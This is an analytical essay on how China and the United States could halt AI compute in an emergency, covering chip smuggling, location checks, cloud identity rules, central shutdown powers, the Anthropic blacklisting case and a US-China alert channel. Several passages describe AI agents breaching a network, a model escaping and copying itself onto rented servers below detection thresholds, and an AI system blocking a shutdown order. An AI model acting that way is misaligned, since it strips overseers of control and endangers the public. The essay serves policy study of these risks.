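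Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Computers often sit in boxes at a data center for weeks or months before anyone installs them. Huang said that when Nvidia tried to inspect the shipments, Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let it check every box (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel then stopped sales to the company. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

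If the manufacturer could not get a large customer to open its boxes, a government with less leverage would struggle to verify that chips were still in a foreign data center, let alone that they had stopped running.

A week earlier, Bloomberg had traced a rack of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips to a data center in Shanghai. A company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are limited to ordinary business. The pledge shows that chips missing from export records can still appear in a lender's records, which Chinese officials could search too.

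### Why Beijing cannot easily count them either

Smuggled chips are mostly a problem for Washington's export controls, but they also make Beijing's inventory of compute less complete, because their owners have reasons to hide them from both governments. Since Beijing issued its 2025 instructions on foreign chips, an owner that connects its machines to the industry ministry's monitoring platform might be admitting to a violation. Connecting them would also create a record that could reach American investigators, who might then cut off the owner's supplier.

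Some owners may report their computing power without reporting the type of chip, though it is unclear how common this is. Such reports would be enough in an emergency, since officials mainly need to know where the machines are and whom to call. Beijing may also prefer not to keep a detailed list of American chips that its companies obtained illegally, because a leak would be embarrassing.

Electricity use would not reveal these chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 660,000 would use roughly 0.9 gigawatts, less than 4 percent of China's data center capacity. Newer chips would need less power for the same amount of computing.

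Cutting the power or network to a data hall stops both the declared and the smuggled servers in it, but only a much wider cut would reach smuggled servers in a building that officials don't know about. Sellers of gray-market computing time also have little reason to check who their customers are, which would make it easier for an escaped model to run on their servers.

### Agreements with host countries

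Neither China nor the United States is publicly known to have an agreement that would let it request an emergency AI halt in a third country and expect an answer the same day. The nearest existing model is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members include the United States, Japan and Australia but not China. Each member must staff a contact point day and night to help preserve evidence and trace suspects. Arranging a shutdown is outside that role, so members would have to agree separately on when a contact point could do it.

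Washington could use its export licenses to get similar promises. The November rule requires new licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The Commerce Department could make a license conditional on a tested shutdown procedure and a named person who can carry it out at night. Tan warns that extending American authority over data centers in other countries would cost those countries revenue and push some of them toward Chinese chips. Host countries might accept a condition limited to emergencies more readily than a ban on Chinese customers, but they would worry that Washington would use it for other purposes.

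China has less to offer in return for such a promise because it has few advanced chips to export. It could still promise its neighbors that it would order a Chinese tenant to stop whenever the host asked. This would require little of Beijing and give the host a second way to stop the machines.

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require makers of advanced chips to build in ways to detect when the chips are diverted to unauthorized countries or users. Congress had not passed it by the time Huang testified.

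One method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within *t* milliseconds can be at most 100 × *t* kilometers away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is within 500 kilometers and cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. A slow answer proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another machine could answer for it.

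In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that lets data-center operators check the location of their chips. Barnett and colleagues had given secure location reporting their lowest readiness rating. Nvidia's software does little to change that assessment, because smugglers can decline to install it.

Nvidia objects to mandatory controls inside chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 and cited American proposals for tracking chips as a security risk. A mandatory location check could therefore lead more Chinese buyers to choose domestic chips, which would not have one. It would also not cover most chips already in China. Nvidia or the US government would hold the resulting list, so Beijing would have to ask the Americans where the chips in its own territory were. Even an accurate location would only tell officials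 which facility to contact about a shutdown.

### Identifying cloud customers

Rules on customer identification have advanced furthest. The November rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries to identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but not the Senate, would go further by giving the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote use, including at data centers inside the United States.

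Tan sets out the main objections. Cloud companies would bear most of the cost of checking customers, while the Commerce Department's export bureau already struggles to enforce the rules on hardware. Customers can hide behind shell companies, disguise their internet addresses or split one large job across several data centers. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, though they are technically able to. China has threatened countermeasures over the new rule.

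These rules could also miss a model running on rented servers during an emergency halt, because they are designed for customers who rent enough computing to train a leading model. Tan suggests starting audits when a customer passes a threshold, but a single copy of a finished model might need only one server with eight chips. A model that rented one server from each of twenty companies would stay far below a threshold meant for training. Identity checks at sign-up would be more useful, provided that small cloud companies carried them out and the model had not stolen a real customer's account.

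Tighter rules may also make some computing harder to track. The black-market price of a rack of B300 chips in China reached $2.8 million in November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). A Chinese company that loses its lease in Malaysia can wait for domestic chips or pay a smuggler. If it pays the smuggler, its computing moves from a data center with a known owner to one that may not be on any list. Tighter rules still make sense as a way to limit China's computing power, but they could make an emergency halt harder.

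### Open models after a domestic halt

Open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 can run on any of this hardware. If researchers found that Kimi K3 could do something so dangerous that the Chinese government ordered every copy stopped, Moonshot could shut down its own service within hours. Chinese cloud companies could remove the model from their services too, but copies in Osaka, Johor and Virginia would keep running.

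A server with eight B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, so one smuggled server in Shanghai could run a copy of a model whose weights take up a terabyte. Datasection's 15,000 chips could run almost 1,900 copies.

Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope, could remove the file quickly. Removal would help most in the first days after release, before many people had downloaded it. Cloud companies could then search their servers for the same file, but an exact comparison would miss any copy that had been retrained even slightly.

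Withdrawing the file could also deprive defenders of a model they need, as Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 in July. Officials could exempt defenders, but they would then have to decide who counted as a defender in each country where the model was running.

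## Whether a central power to shut down compute makes AI safer

A government that can stop most of a country's AI compute with a few orders may end an emergency quickly, but only after it learns of the emergency. Chinese officials acted very quickly against SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in 2020 once the top leaders gave clear orders, but local officials had already hidden both outbreaks for weeks or months. A central shutdown power would therefore probably make AI safer only if many people could warn the top leaders without local officials being able to silence them, and if those leaders could not easily use the power against their critics.

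### The case for central power

Supporters of central power argue that it leaves fewer parties to persuade, such as three state-owned carriers instead of 60 data-center operators.

A central authority can also act before it has complete proof. A company that suspends a customer on weak evidence risks a lawsuit, but a government can decide to accept some mistakes. China acted early against swine flu in 2009. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* (Chan, Chen and Xu, 2010) reports that when the World Health Organization raised its alert level on April 28, Premier Wen Jiabao called a cabinet meeting, although China had no reported cases. China then quarantined travelers from Mexico. The Mexican government called the quarantine unjustified and sent a plane to bring its citizens home.

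Finally, a general order applies to every developer, so no firm loses customers to rivals by pausing alone. Anthropic would have lost customers this way if it had agreed to withdraw Fable in June. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that voluntary pauses by industry can end the race between states. They also point out that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to one company's managers.

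Chinese officials make a broader version of this argument. They say their system can concentrate resources on major tasks, and in a June 2020 white paper the government credited the Party's centralized leadership with containing COVID-19.

### How officials hid SARS from Beijing

Critics reply that officials in a centralized system hide bad news from the people with the power to act. China's two outbreaks are a good test because officials concealed them at first, and the central government then acted quickly.

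| Stage | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known cases | November 16, 2002, in Guangdong province | December 2019, in Wuhan |
| Local officials tell the public | February 11, 2003 | December 31, 2019 |
| Top leaders order full mobilization | April 17, 2003 | January 20, 2020 |
| First drastic measures | Late April 2003 | January 23, 2020 |
| Outbreak under control | June 2003 | End of February 2020 |

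SARS is a viral lung disease that killed 349 people in mainland China. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), a team of experts sent a report on it to Guangdong's health bureau on January 27, 2003. The report was marked "top secret", and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most health workers were away for the New Year holiday. Secrecy rules kept Guangdong from warning other provinces or Hong Kong.

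By March, SARS had reached Beijing. The city government hid its extent from the Party leadership while the national legislature was meeting, and military hospitals withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. Officials feared they would lose promotions if they reported bad news. On April 2, Wen's cabinet declared the disease under effective control, relying on a briefing from the ministry.

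An outsider, the retired military surgeon Jiang Yanyong, exposed the deception. He wrote to two television stations, which did nothing, and *Time* magazine then published his account. About a week later, on April 17, according to the China scholar Fewsmith, the Party's highest decision-making body, the Politburo Standing Committee, warned officials not to delay reports or cover up cases.

After that, the government moved quickly. Within three days the health minister and Beijing's mayor had lost their posts. Chan and colleagues record that 7,000 workers built a SARS hospital in eight days. Beijing had quarantined 18,000 people by May 7, and the WHO lifted its warning against travel to the city on June 24. The Politburo's order had come 80 days after the secret report, and it took another 68 days to bring the disease under control.

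Concealment explains only part of the delay. Nobody knew at first what caused SARS, and the January report did not describe it as especially contagious. Canada, with a very different political system, also struggled to contain it.

The order of April 17 did not end false reporting. The Institute of Medicine notes that when leaders demanded fewer cases, the reported number soon fell. False reporting would be a serious problem in an emergency halt, because a provincial official given an hour to confirm that a data center is off might confirm it before the shutdown is complete.

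### Wuhan and the cost of delay

After SARS, China built an online system to prevent a repeat by letting hospitals report cases directly to national health officials. But The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals in Wuhan had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system.

According to *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China*, Wuhan's disease control center made its first report to the city's health commission on December 8, 2019. Most accounts say hospital doctors first raised the alarm in the last days of December. On January 3, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. The city then reported no new cases for more than a week, while local and provincial legislatures were meeting. Wuhan's mayor later said he could release such information only with his superiors' authorization.

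Central leaders shared responsibility with local officials. Xi Jinping later said he had given instructions about the outbreak on January 7, almost two weeks before the government told the public that the virus was spreading between people. On January 23, three days after that announcement, the authorities closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. *COVID-19 Vaccination Strategy in China* reports that strict measures had controlled the spread by the end of February.

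*Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* fitted a model to the reported cases and estimated that starting China's control measures one week earlier would have prevented 57 percent of confirmed cases and deaths. Starting three weeks earlier would have prevented 93 percent. Shengjie Lai and colleagues got higher figures for cases, 66 and 95 percent. These estimates assume that the government could have imposed the same measures when the danger was less obvious, which is doubtful.

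The first pair of figures fits steady exponential growth. If acting a week earlier leaves 43 percent of the cases, acting three weeks earlier leaves 0.43³, or about 8 percent. At that rate, cases would have doubled roughly every six days.

If each copy of an escaped AI model sets up another every six hours, the number of copies doubles more than twenty times as fast as the epidemic did. Officials would get the same 57 percent reduction by acting about seven hours earlier, as long as the copies kept finding servers. Wuhan was closed three days after the announcement, which was fast for an epidemic but would be far too slow for such a model.

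Most Chinese companies' reports of cybersecurity incidents also go through a provincial office first. An official there who wants to protect the region's data-center industry could delay a report, as health officials did in Wuhan.

### Why many observers are better at warning

Unlike a complete halt, which needs everyone to comply, a warning needs only one person to speak up. If each of *N* independent observers would report a danger with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* = 0.1, the chance of a warning is 10 percent with one observer and 88 percent with twenty.

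The benefit shrinks if all the reports go through one office. If that office passes on bad news only half the time, the chance that the leaders hear of the danger falls from 88 to 44 percent. A second such office above it lowers the chance to 22 percent. This is roughly what happened to the doctors' reports in Guangdong and Wuhan.

The observers also have to be independent. If twenty engineers fear the same boss, they may all stay silent, and the chance of a warning could again be close to 10 percent. More observers also mean more false alarms, which somebody has to be able to check quickly. If each engineer has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a given week, officials will receive at least one in 18 percent of weeks, or nine or ten weeks a year.

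Independent observers can also correct a central authority's mistake if they have access to the evidence. In February 2003, the chief virologist of China's national disease center examined two samples and announced that chlamydia, a type of bacteria, caused SARS. *Pains and Gains from China's Experiences with Emerging Epidemics* reports that another research group had evidence of a new coronavirus, but its work was overlooked. Only the national center could legally hold samples of the virus, so scientists from other government bodies who went to Guangdong for samples came back with none. An AI regulator that kept all incident data to itself would risk a similar mistake.

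The American cases from the summer of 2026 show some advantages of having many observers. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in Fable, and Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents and announced the intrusion without needing anyone's approval. Jackson (2026) argues more generally in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and local governments, as well as national policy, can help a country withstand AI accidents.

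But private ownership does not guarantee openness. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the theft secret for a year. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June 2026 but let the test continue. Any large company is a hierarchy in which employees may hide bad news from their managers, and managers may hide it from the public.

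The main difference is that American victims, competitors and journalists can usually publish what they find without official permission. In China in 2003, it took a foreign magazine to raise the alarm. So the useful power to spread widely is the power to raise an alarm, and a country can do that while letting only a few people order a halt.

### One command channel as a target

A central off switch also gives attackers one thing to aim at. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours, largely by using the companies' own remote controls for circuit breakers. Attackers who took over a national system for switching off data centers could use it in a similar way, against more valuable targets.

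Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to threaten each other's most dangerous AI projects with sabotage, including covert cyberattacks. A state that wanted to disable its rival's AI industry would find it much easier to do so through a single command channel than by attacking hundreds of separate data centers.

An insider could misuse the shutdown channel or trigger it by mistake. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming missile because he thought a drill was real. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. A mistaken halt of AI compute would take longer to reverse, because operators would have to restart the machines and their customers' software.

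The AI system itself could block the shutdown order, or send one to the computers that defenders were using to look for the system. OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's internal network in July, so officials should not assume that the network carrying a shutdown order is safe.

Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems that leave little time to catch errors. A command that shuts down computing in thousands of buildings within minutes would leave almost no time. China is not publicly known to have such a command. Without one, officials would have to contact the carriers, grid companies and cloud operators, whose staff could notice a forged order. Automating those steps would make a shutdown faster but would remove the people who could catch a mistake.

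### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Another objection is that leaders could use a shutdown power against critics or competitors. The closest American case came in early 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The designation was milder than a shutdown order would be, because it restricted who could buy from Anthropic but did not stop any computers.

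The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

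Two social media posts led government agencies to block access to Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes some agencies doing so the same day, a Friday. Others, including the Treasury, followed the next week.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. She also found that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo written after both posts. Its complaints included Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

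Officials' other actions also made the security concern hard to believe. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services. On March 4, the day after the formal decision was signed, the official who wrote the memo told the company that they were "very close" to a contract. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcement. The deal shows how a competitor can benefit from such a designation, though it does not show that the Pentagon meant to help one.

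The Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a second law. A federal appeals court in Washington reviewed that designation separately and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the Pentagon's concerns reasonable, including the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

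At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that even if the Pentagon did not fear a real-time kill switch, it could worry that Claude was unpredictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that every AI model is opaque in this way, so the concern does not explain why the Pentagon singled out one company.

The September ruling did not overturn Lin's, because it concerned a different law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

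Lin's finding about the motive is more convincing, because it rests largely on what officials wrote at the time. But the appeals ruling may matter more for a future shutdown power, because it suggests some judges will defer to the government on AI and national security even when there is strong evidence of another motive.

The case also shows that courts can be slow to help. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures while she considered them, but in April the appeals court refused to do the same for the parallel designation. It said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A company whose main product was offline for six months might go out of business before it could win its case.

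China has had similar cases, with no independent court to review them. Regulators summoned Jack Ma and stopped Ant Group's stock offering less than two weeks after he publicly criticized financial regulation. They also had genuine concerns about Ant's lending, so, as in the Pentagon's case, it is hard to tell whether they acted for the reason they gave.

According to Lin's ruling, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon wants it that way so that a supplier cannot disable its tools in a war. In an emergency, the Pentagon or its contractors would have to shut down those copies themselves.

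### A switch too costly to use

Officials may also hesitate to order a shutdown that would do a lot of damage. Suppose an AI system will cause harm *H* with probability *p*, and a shutdown would prevent that harm but do damage *C*. The shutdown is worth ordering when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*H*.

If a nationwide halt would cost $20 billion and prevent $100 billion in harm, officials should wait until they think the harm is at least 20 percent likely. If suspending one company's service would prevent the same harm for $200 million, they should act at 0.2 percent. A government with only the nationwide switch would therefore wait for much stronger evidence, even if it calculated perfectly. If copies of the AI were doubling every six hours, one more day of investigation would mean sixteen times as many copies.

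Officials would probably wait longer than the formula implies, because they would get the blame for a false alarm. Guangdong's leaders considered the effect on the local economy when deciding whether to publicize SARS. They delayed, and SARS still cost China about $6.1 billion, or 0.5 percent of its economic output, by the Asian Development Bank's estimate.

A central authority with the power to shut down compute could start by suspending one account or one model and go further only if that failed. But state ownership of the networks and power grid helps least with these narrow steps, which officials would be most willing to take early.

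### Which safeguards meet which objection

Requiring several people to approve a halt makes a central power harder to hijack. For example, five officials might hold keys, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a halt because of deception or pressure, and a 5 percent chance of failing to approve a needed one.

| Approvals required | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance that a needed halt fails |
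|---|---|---|
| One official acting alone | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 23% | Almost zero |
| All five | Almost zero | 23% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring three of five key-holders to agree is much better than relying on one official on both counts. ICANN, which coordinates web addresses, has a similar rule requiring at least three of seven trusted people to be present to use the internet's master address key. But the calculation assumes that the key-holders judge independently. Five appointees of the same president, or five officials whose careers depend on the same Party leadership, might be little better than one. The AI Kill Switch Act would require even less, only that the homeland security secretary consult two colleagues. A better group might include a judge, a technical expert with a fixed term and someone from the opposition party.

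Published triggers help against political misuse because a court can compare the government's reasons with them. One of the two laws the Pentagon used required it to consider less intrusive measures first. Lin ruled against the Pentagon partly because it could not show that it had done so. The requirement did not stop the designation in February, so a written rule works best if someone outside the agency has to check compliance before an order takes effect or soon after.

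Time limits on shutdown orders help reduce both misuse and official hesitation. An order that expires after three days unless an independent panel renews it is less disruptive than an open-ended one, so officials can justify it on weaker evidence. It also prevents a government from keeping a critic offline while a lawsuit continues. The panel would need proof that investigators had looked for dormant copies, or the halt might end too early.

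| Objection | Safeguards that help most | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officials hide bad news | Direct reports from companies, employees and victims to the authority that can order a halt | Local officials pressure people not to report |
| One channel is one target | Approval by three of five key-holders; people at each site who check the order | An attack on communications delays everyone |
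| Leaders punish critics or competitors | Published triggers, written reasons, court review within days | Judges defer to claims about national security |
| The switch is too costly to use | Narrow first steps, short time limits | A narrow halt misses some copies |

The United States could adopt most of these safeguards by law, and its press and courts already provide some of these checks. China could adopt time limits, published triggers and direct reporting without changing its political system. Independent key-holders and court review would be much harder, because the Party appoints the officials and oversees the judges. Direct reporting is probably the most valuable change for Beijing, but Wuhan showed that it is not enough if the people reporting still need local officials' approval.

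## The US-China alert channel and what each side can credibly promise

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Neither has promised to shut anything down after a warning. For both countries to halt, each government would also have to believe that the other was stopping its own computers. Being able to shut them down quickly does not guarantee that the other side will believe it is happening.

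### The diplomacy of 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They signed nothing on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

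| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 20 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposes an alert system to Vice Premier He Lifeng | US proposal |
| September 25–26 | Both governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Agreed, in separate public statements |
| November 10 | Bessent says he also expects exchanges on testing models | US expectation |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi discuss "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen | Agreed orally, no details |
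| November 20 | Bessent says the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Agreed orally, by his account |

Bessent made his proposal after a weekend of talks in New York. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that he wanted a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed AI. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

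Beijing accepted within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The American one refers to "SI incidents", because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) did not use it. The difference could matter if an American official later decided that "SI" covered only the most advanced models.

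The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, published a few hours before the White House announced the channel, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That description is still fair, since neither government has published a signed text.

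The Shenzhen understandings are vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its chip export rules just before they met. The next day, Bessent told CNBC about the understanding on military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, Faisal (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

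Unwritten understandings are easy to dispute later. After the May summit, the White House's account mentioned rare earth supplies, while China's main account did not, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. By September, US officials were complaining that China was delivering too little.

### What the channel would carry

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has published anything that requires the sender or receiver of an alert to stop a model, cut off a data center or admit an inspector. The dialogue also includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury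 Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

As of November 17, the public did not know who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would have to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent runs the Treasury and He Lifeng oversees China's economic policy, but the officials who would act on an alert work elsewhere, mainly in the Commerce and Homeland Security departments and in China's internet regulator, the CAC. An alert that arrived at the Treasury at 3 a.m. could take hours to reach someone who could act on it.

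The usual model for such a channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Al-Sayed (2026) explains in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the American and Russian centers still work around the clock, but she warns against copying the original's limitations. Treaties specify what the nuclear centers must send. For example, a 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. AI has no equivalent list of required notifications. The centers also depend on these treaties. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notifications that the treaty required.

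A government can also report only what it knows. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering its own role. Even if it had called the White House immediately, an alert would have reached Beijing only about a day before the public announcement.

An alert may also be hard to believe. Suppose Chinese power companies come under attack, and Washington tells Beijing that an escaped American AI model is responsible. A government that had ordered the attack might send the same message. American and Chinese security experts have warned that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an AI incident was an attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Besides a hotline, they proposed keeping AI away from nuclear systems and requiring human control over major cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem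 Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

Washington's message would be more convincing if it included something an attacker would not want to give away, such as the addresses of the servers involved or proof that the model's developer had shut it down. But details that help China defend itself might also show it how to attack. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity despite American accusations that China steals AI technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes that the two sides might begin with non-sensitive technical information.

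### How governments make promises believable

A credible commitment is a promise the other side has reason to believe will be kept even when keeping it hurts the side that made it. In the classic account, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by limiting their own choices, because others then know what they will do. One of his examples is a company's "right" to be sued, which helps it borrow because a lender would hardly deal with a borrower it could not take to court. By this reasoning, a government that courts can overrule may be easier to trust, but only if the courts would enforce its promise. An American judge would be more likely to block a shutdown than to order one because the United States had promised it to China.

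Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes negotiation as two games at once, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home who have to accept the deal. A leader may break a promise on purpose, or may be forced to break it because those people refuse to go along. Putnam calls the second case involuntary defection. A president who sincerely promised a halt could lose in court or fail to get a law through the Senate. Xi faces fewer of these obstacles, but he still depends on provinces with computing targets to meet and on companies that could stall.

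James Fearon (1994) explained in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* how domestic politics could make threats more believable. In his model, two states in a public crisis can each escalate, back down or attack. A leader who escalates and then backs down is punished politically at home. Fearon calls this penalty an audience cost, and it grows as the crisis goes on. A rival that sees this should take the threat more seriously. Fearon suggested that democracies therefore have an advantage, because voters can remove a leader.

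Jessica Weeks questioned that advantage in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argued that an autocrat also risks punishment for backing down if powerful insiders disapprove of it and can act together against him, and if foreigners can see this. She found that states were no less likely to resist threats from democracies than threats from most autocracies. China's Communist Party once looked like a good example of insiders who could restrain a leader. It has been a weaker example since China abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and Xi removed many senior officials, and outsiders can see little of what the remaining officials think.

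Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubt that audience costs matter much anywhere. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they looked for these costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided clear commitments, the public cared more about the policy than about the leader's consistency, and authoritarian rivals did not interpret democratic politics as the theory assumes. The Shenzhen meeting fits the finding that leaders avoid clear commitments, since "minimum guardrails" is too vague for anyone to catch Trump or Xi breaking a promise. Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, has since written about US-China relations over AI in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

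Fearon's theory is also about threats to fight, not promises to halt AI. American voters might punish a president for shutting down the country's AI industry while China's kept running, and reward one who broke his promise and refused. In that case, audience costs would make the promise less credible.

### When halting is worth the risk

Suppose a joint halt is worth 10 to each country. A country that halts alone loses 5, because it bears the cost and the danger continues abroad. A country that doesn't halt gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country halts, halting is worth

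10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5,

which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than one in three. Two governments that both want the joint halt can therefore fail to get it because each thinks the other probably won't act.

The next table compares two hypothetical countries. Country A's government can order a halt that works within two hours, but outsiders can't check whether it has given the order. Country B needs two days and often fails to stop everything, but foreign customers and journalists would quickly notice if it didn't try.

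| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a halt works if the government sincerely orders it | 95% | 60% |
| The other country's estimate that it will sincerely order one | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of a halt, as the other country sees it | 28.5% | 42% |
| Is this above one in three? | No | Yes |

A has good reason to halt if it considers only B's promise. B has no such reason, so it keeps its computers running. If A realizes this, it does the same, and both get 0. The joint halt fails because of the country with the better switch. Making A's switch perfect would not help, because B's estimate of the chance of a halt would rise only to 30 percent. Slightly more confidence in A's sincerity would help. If B's confidence rose from 30 to 36 percent, its estimate would be just over 34 percent.

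Being able to see whether the other side has halted also reduces the loss from a mistake. If B could tell within hours that A was still running and restart its own computers, it might lose 1 instead of 5 by halting alone. The required chance would then fall to one in eleven, or about 9 percent, which A easily meets.

The example assumes that a country gains nothing by staying online while the other halts. If it gains *g*, halting is the better choice only when *p* is greater than 5/(15 − *g*). When *g* is 5, the other side must be more likely than not to halt. When *g* is 10 or more, halting is never the better choice, however trustworthy the other side is.

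The gain depends on what the governments want to stop. An escaped model that attacks both countries would also harm the one that let it run, so *g* would be small. A long pause in training is much harder to agree on, because whoever kept training could take the lead. Speed also matters more against an escaped model. If its copies doubled every six hours, there would be 256 times as many after B's two days, and a joint halt with B would no longer be worth 10.

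### How the two countries compare

The real countries only partly resemble A and B. The table applies four tests to each country: whether it can halt, whether it wants to, whether the other side can see it halt, and whether its promise will last.

| Test | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Few carriers and grid companies to reach; needs private firms for precise steps | Few large cloud companies to reach; weak legal powers over power and networks |
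| Willingness | Leaders call for safeguards, but have not offered a halt | President resists limits, but officials have withdrawn a leading model |
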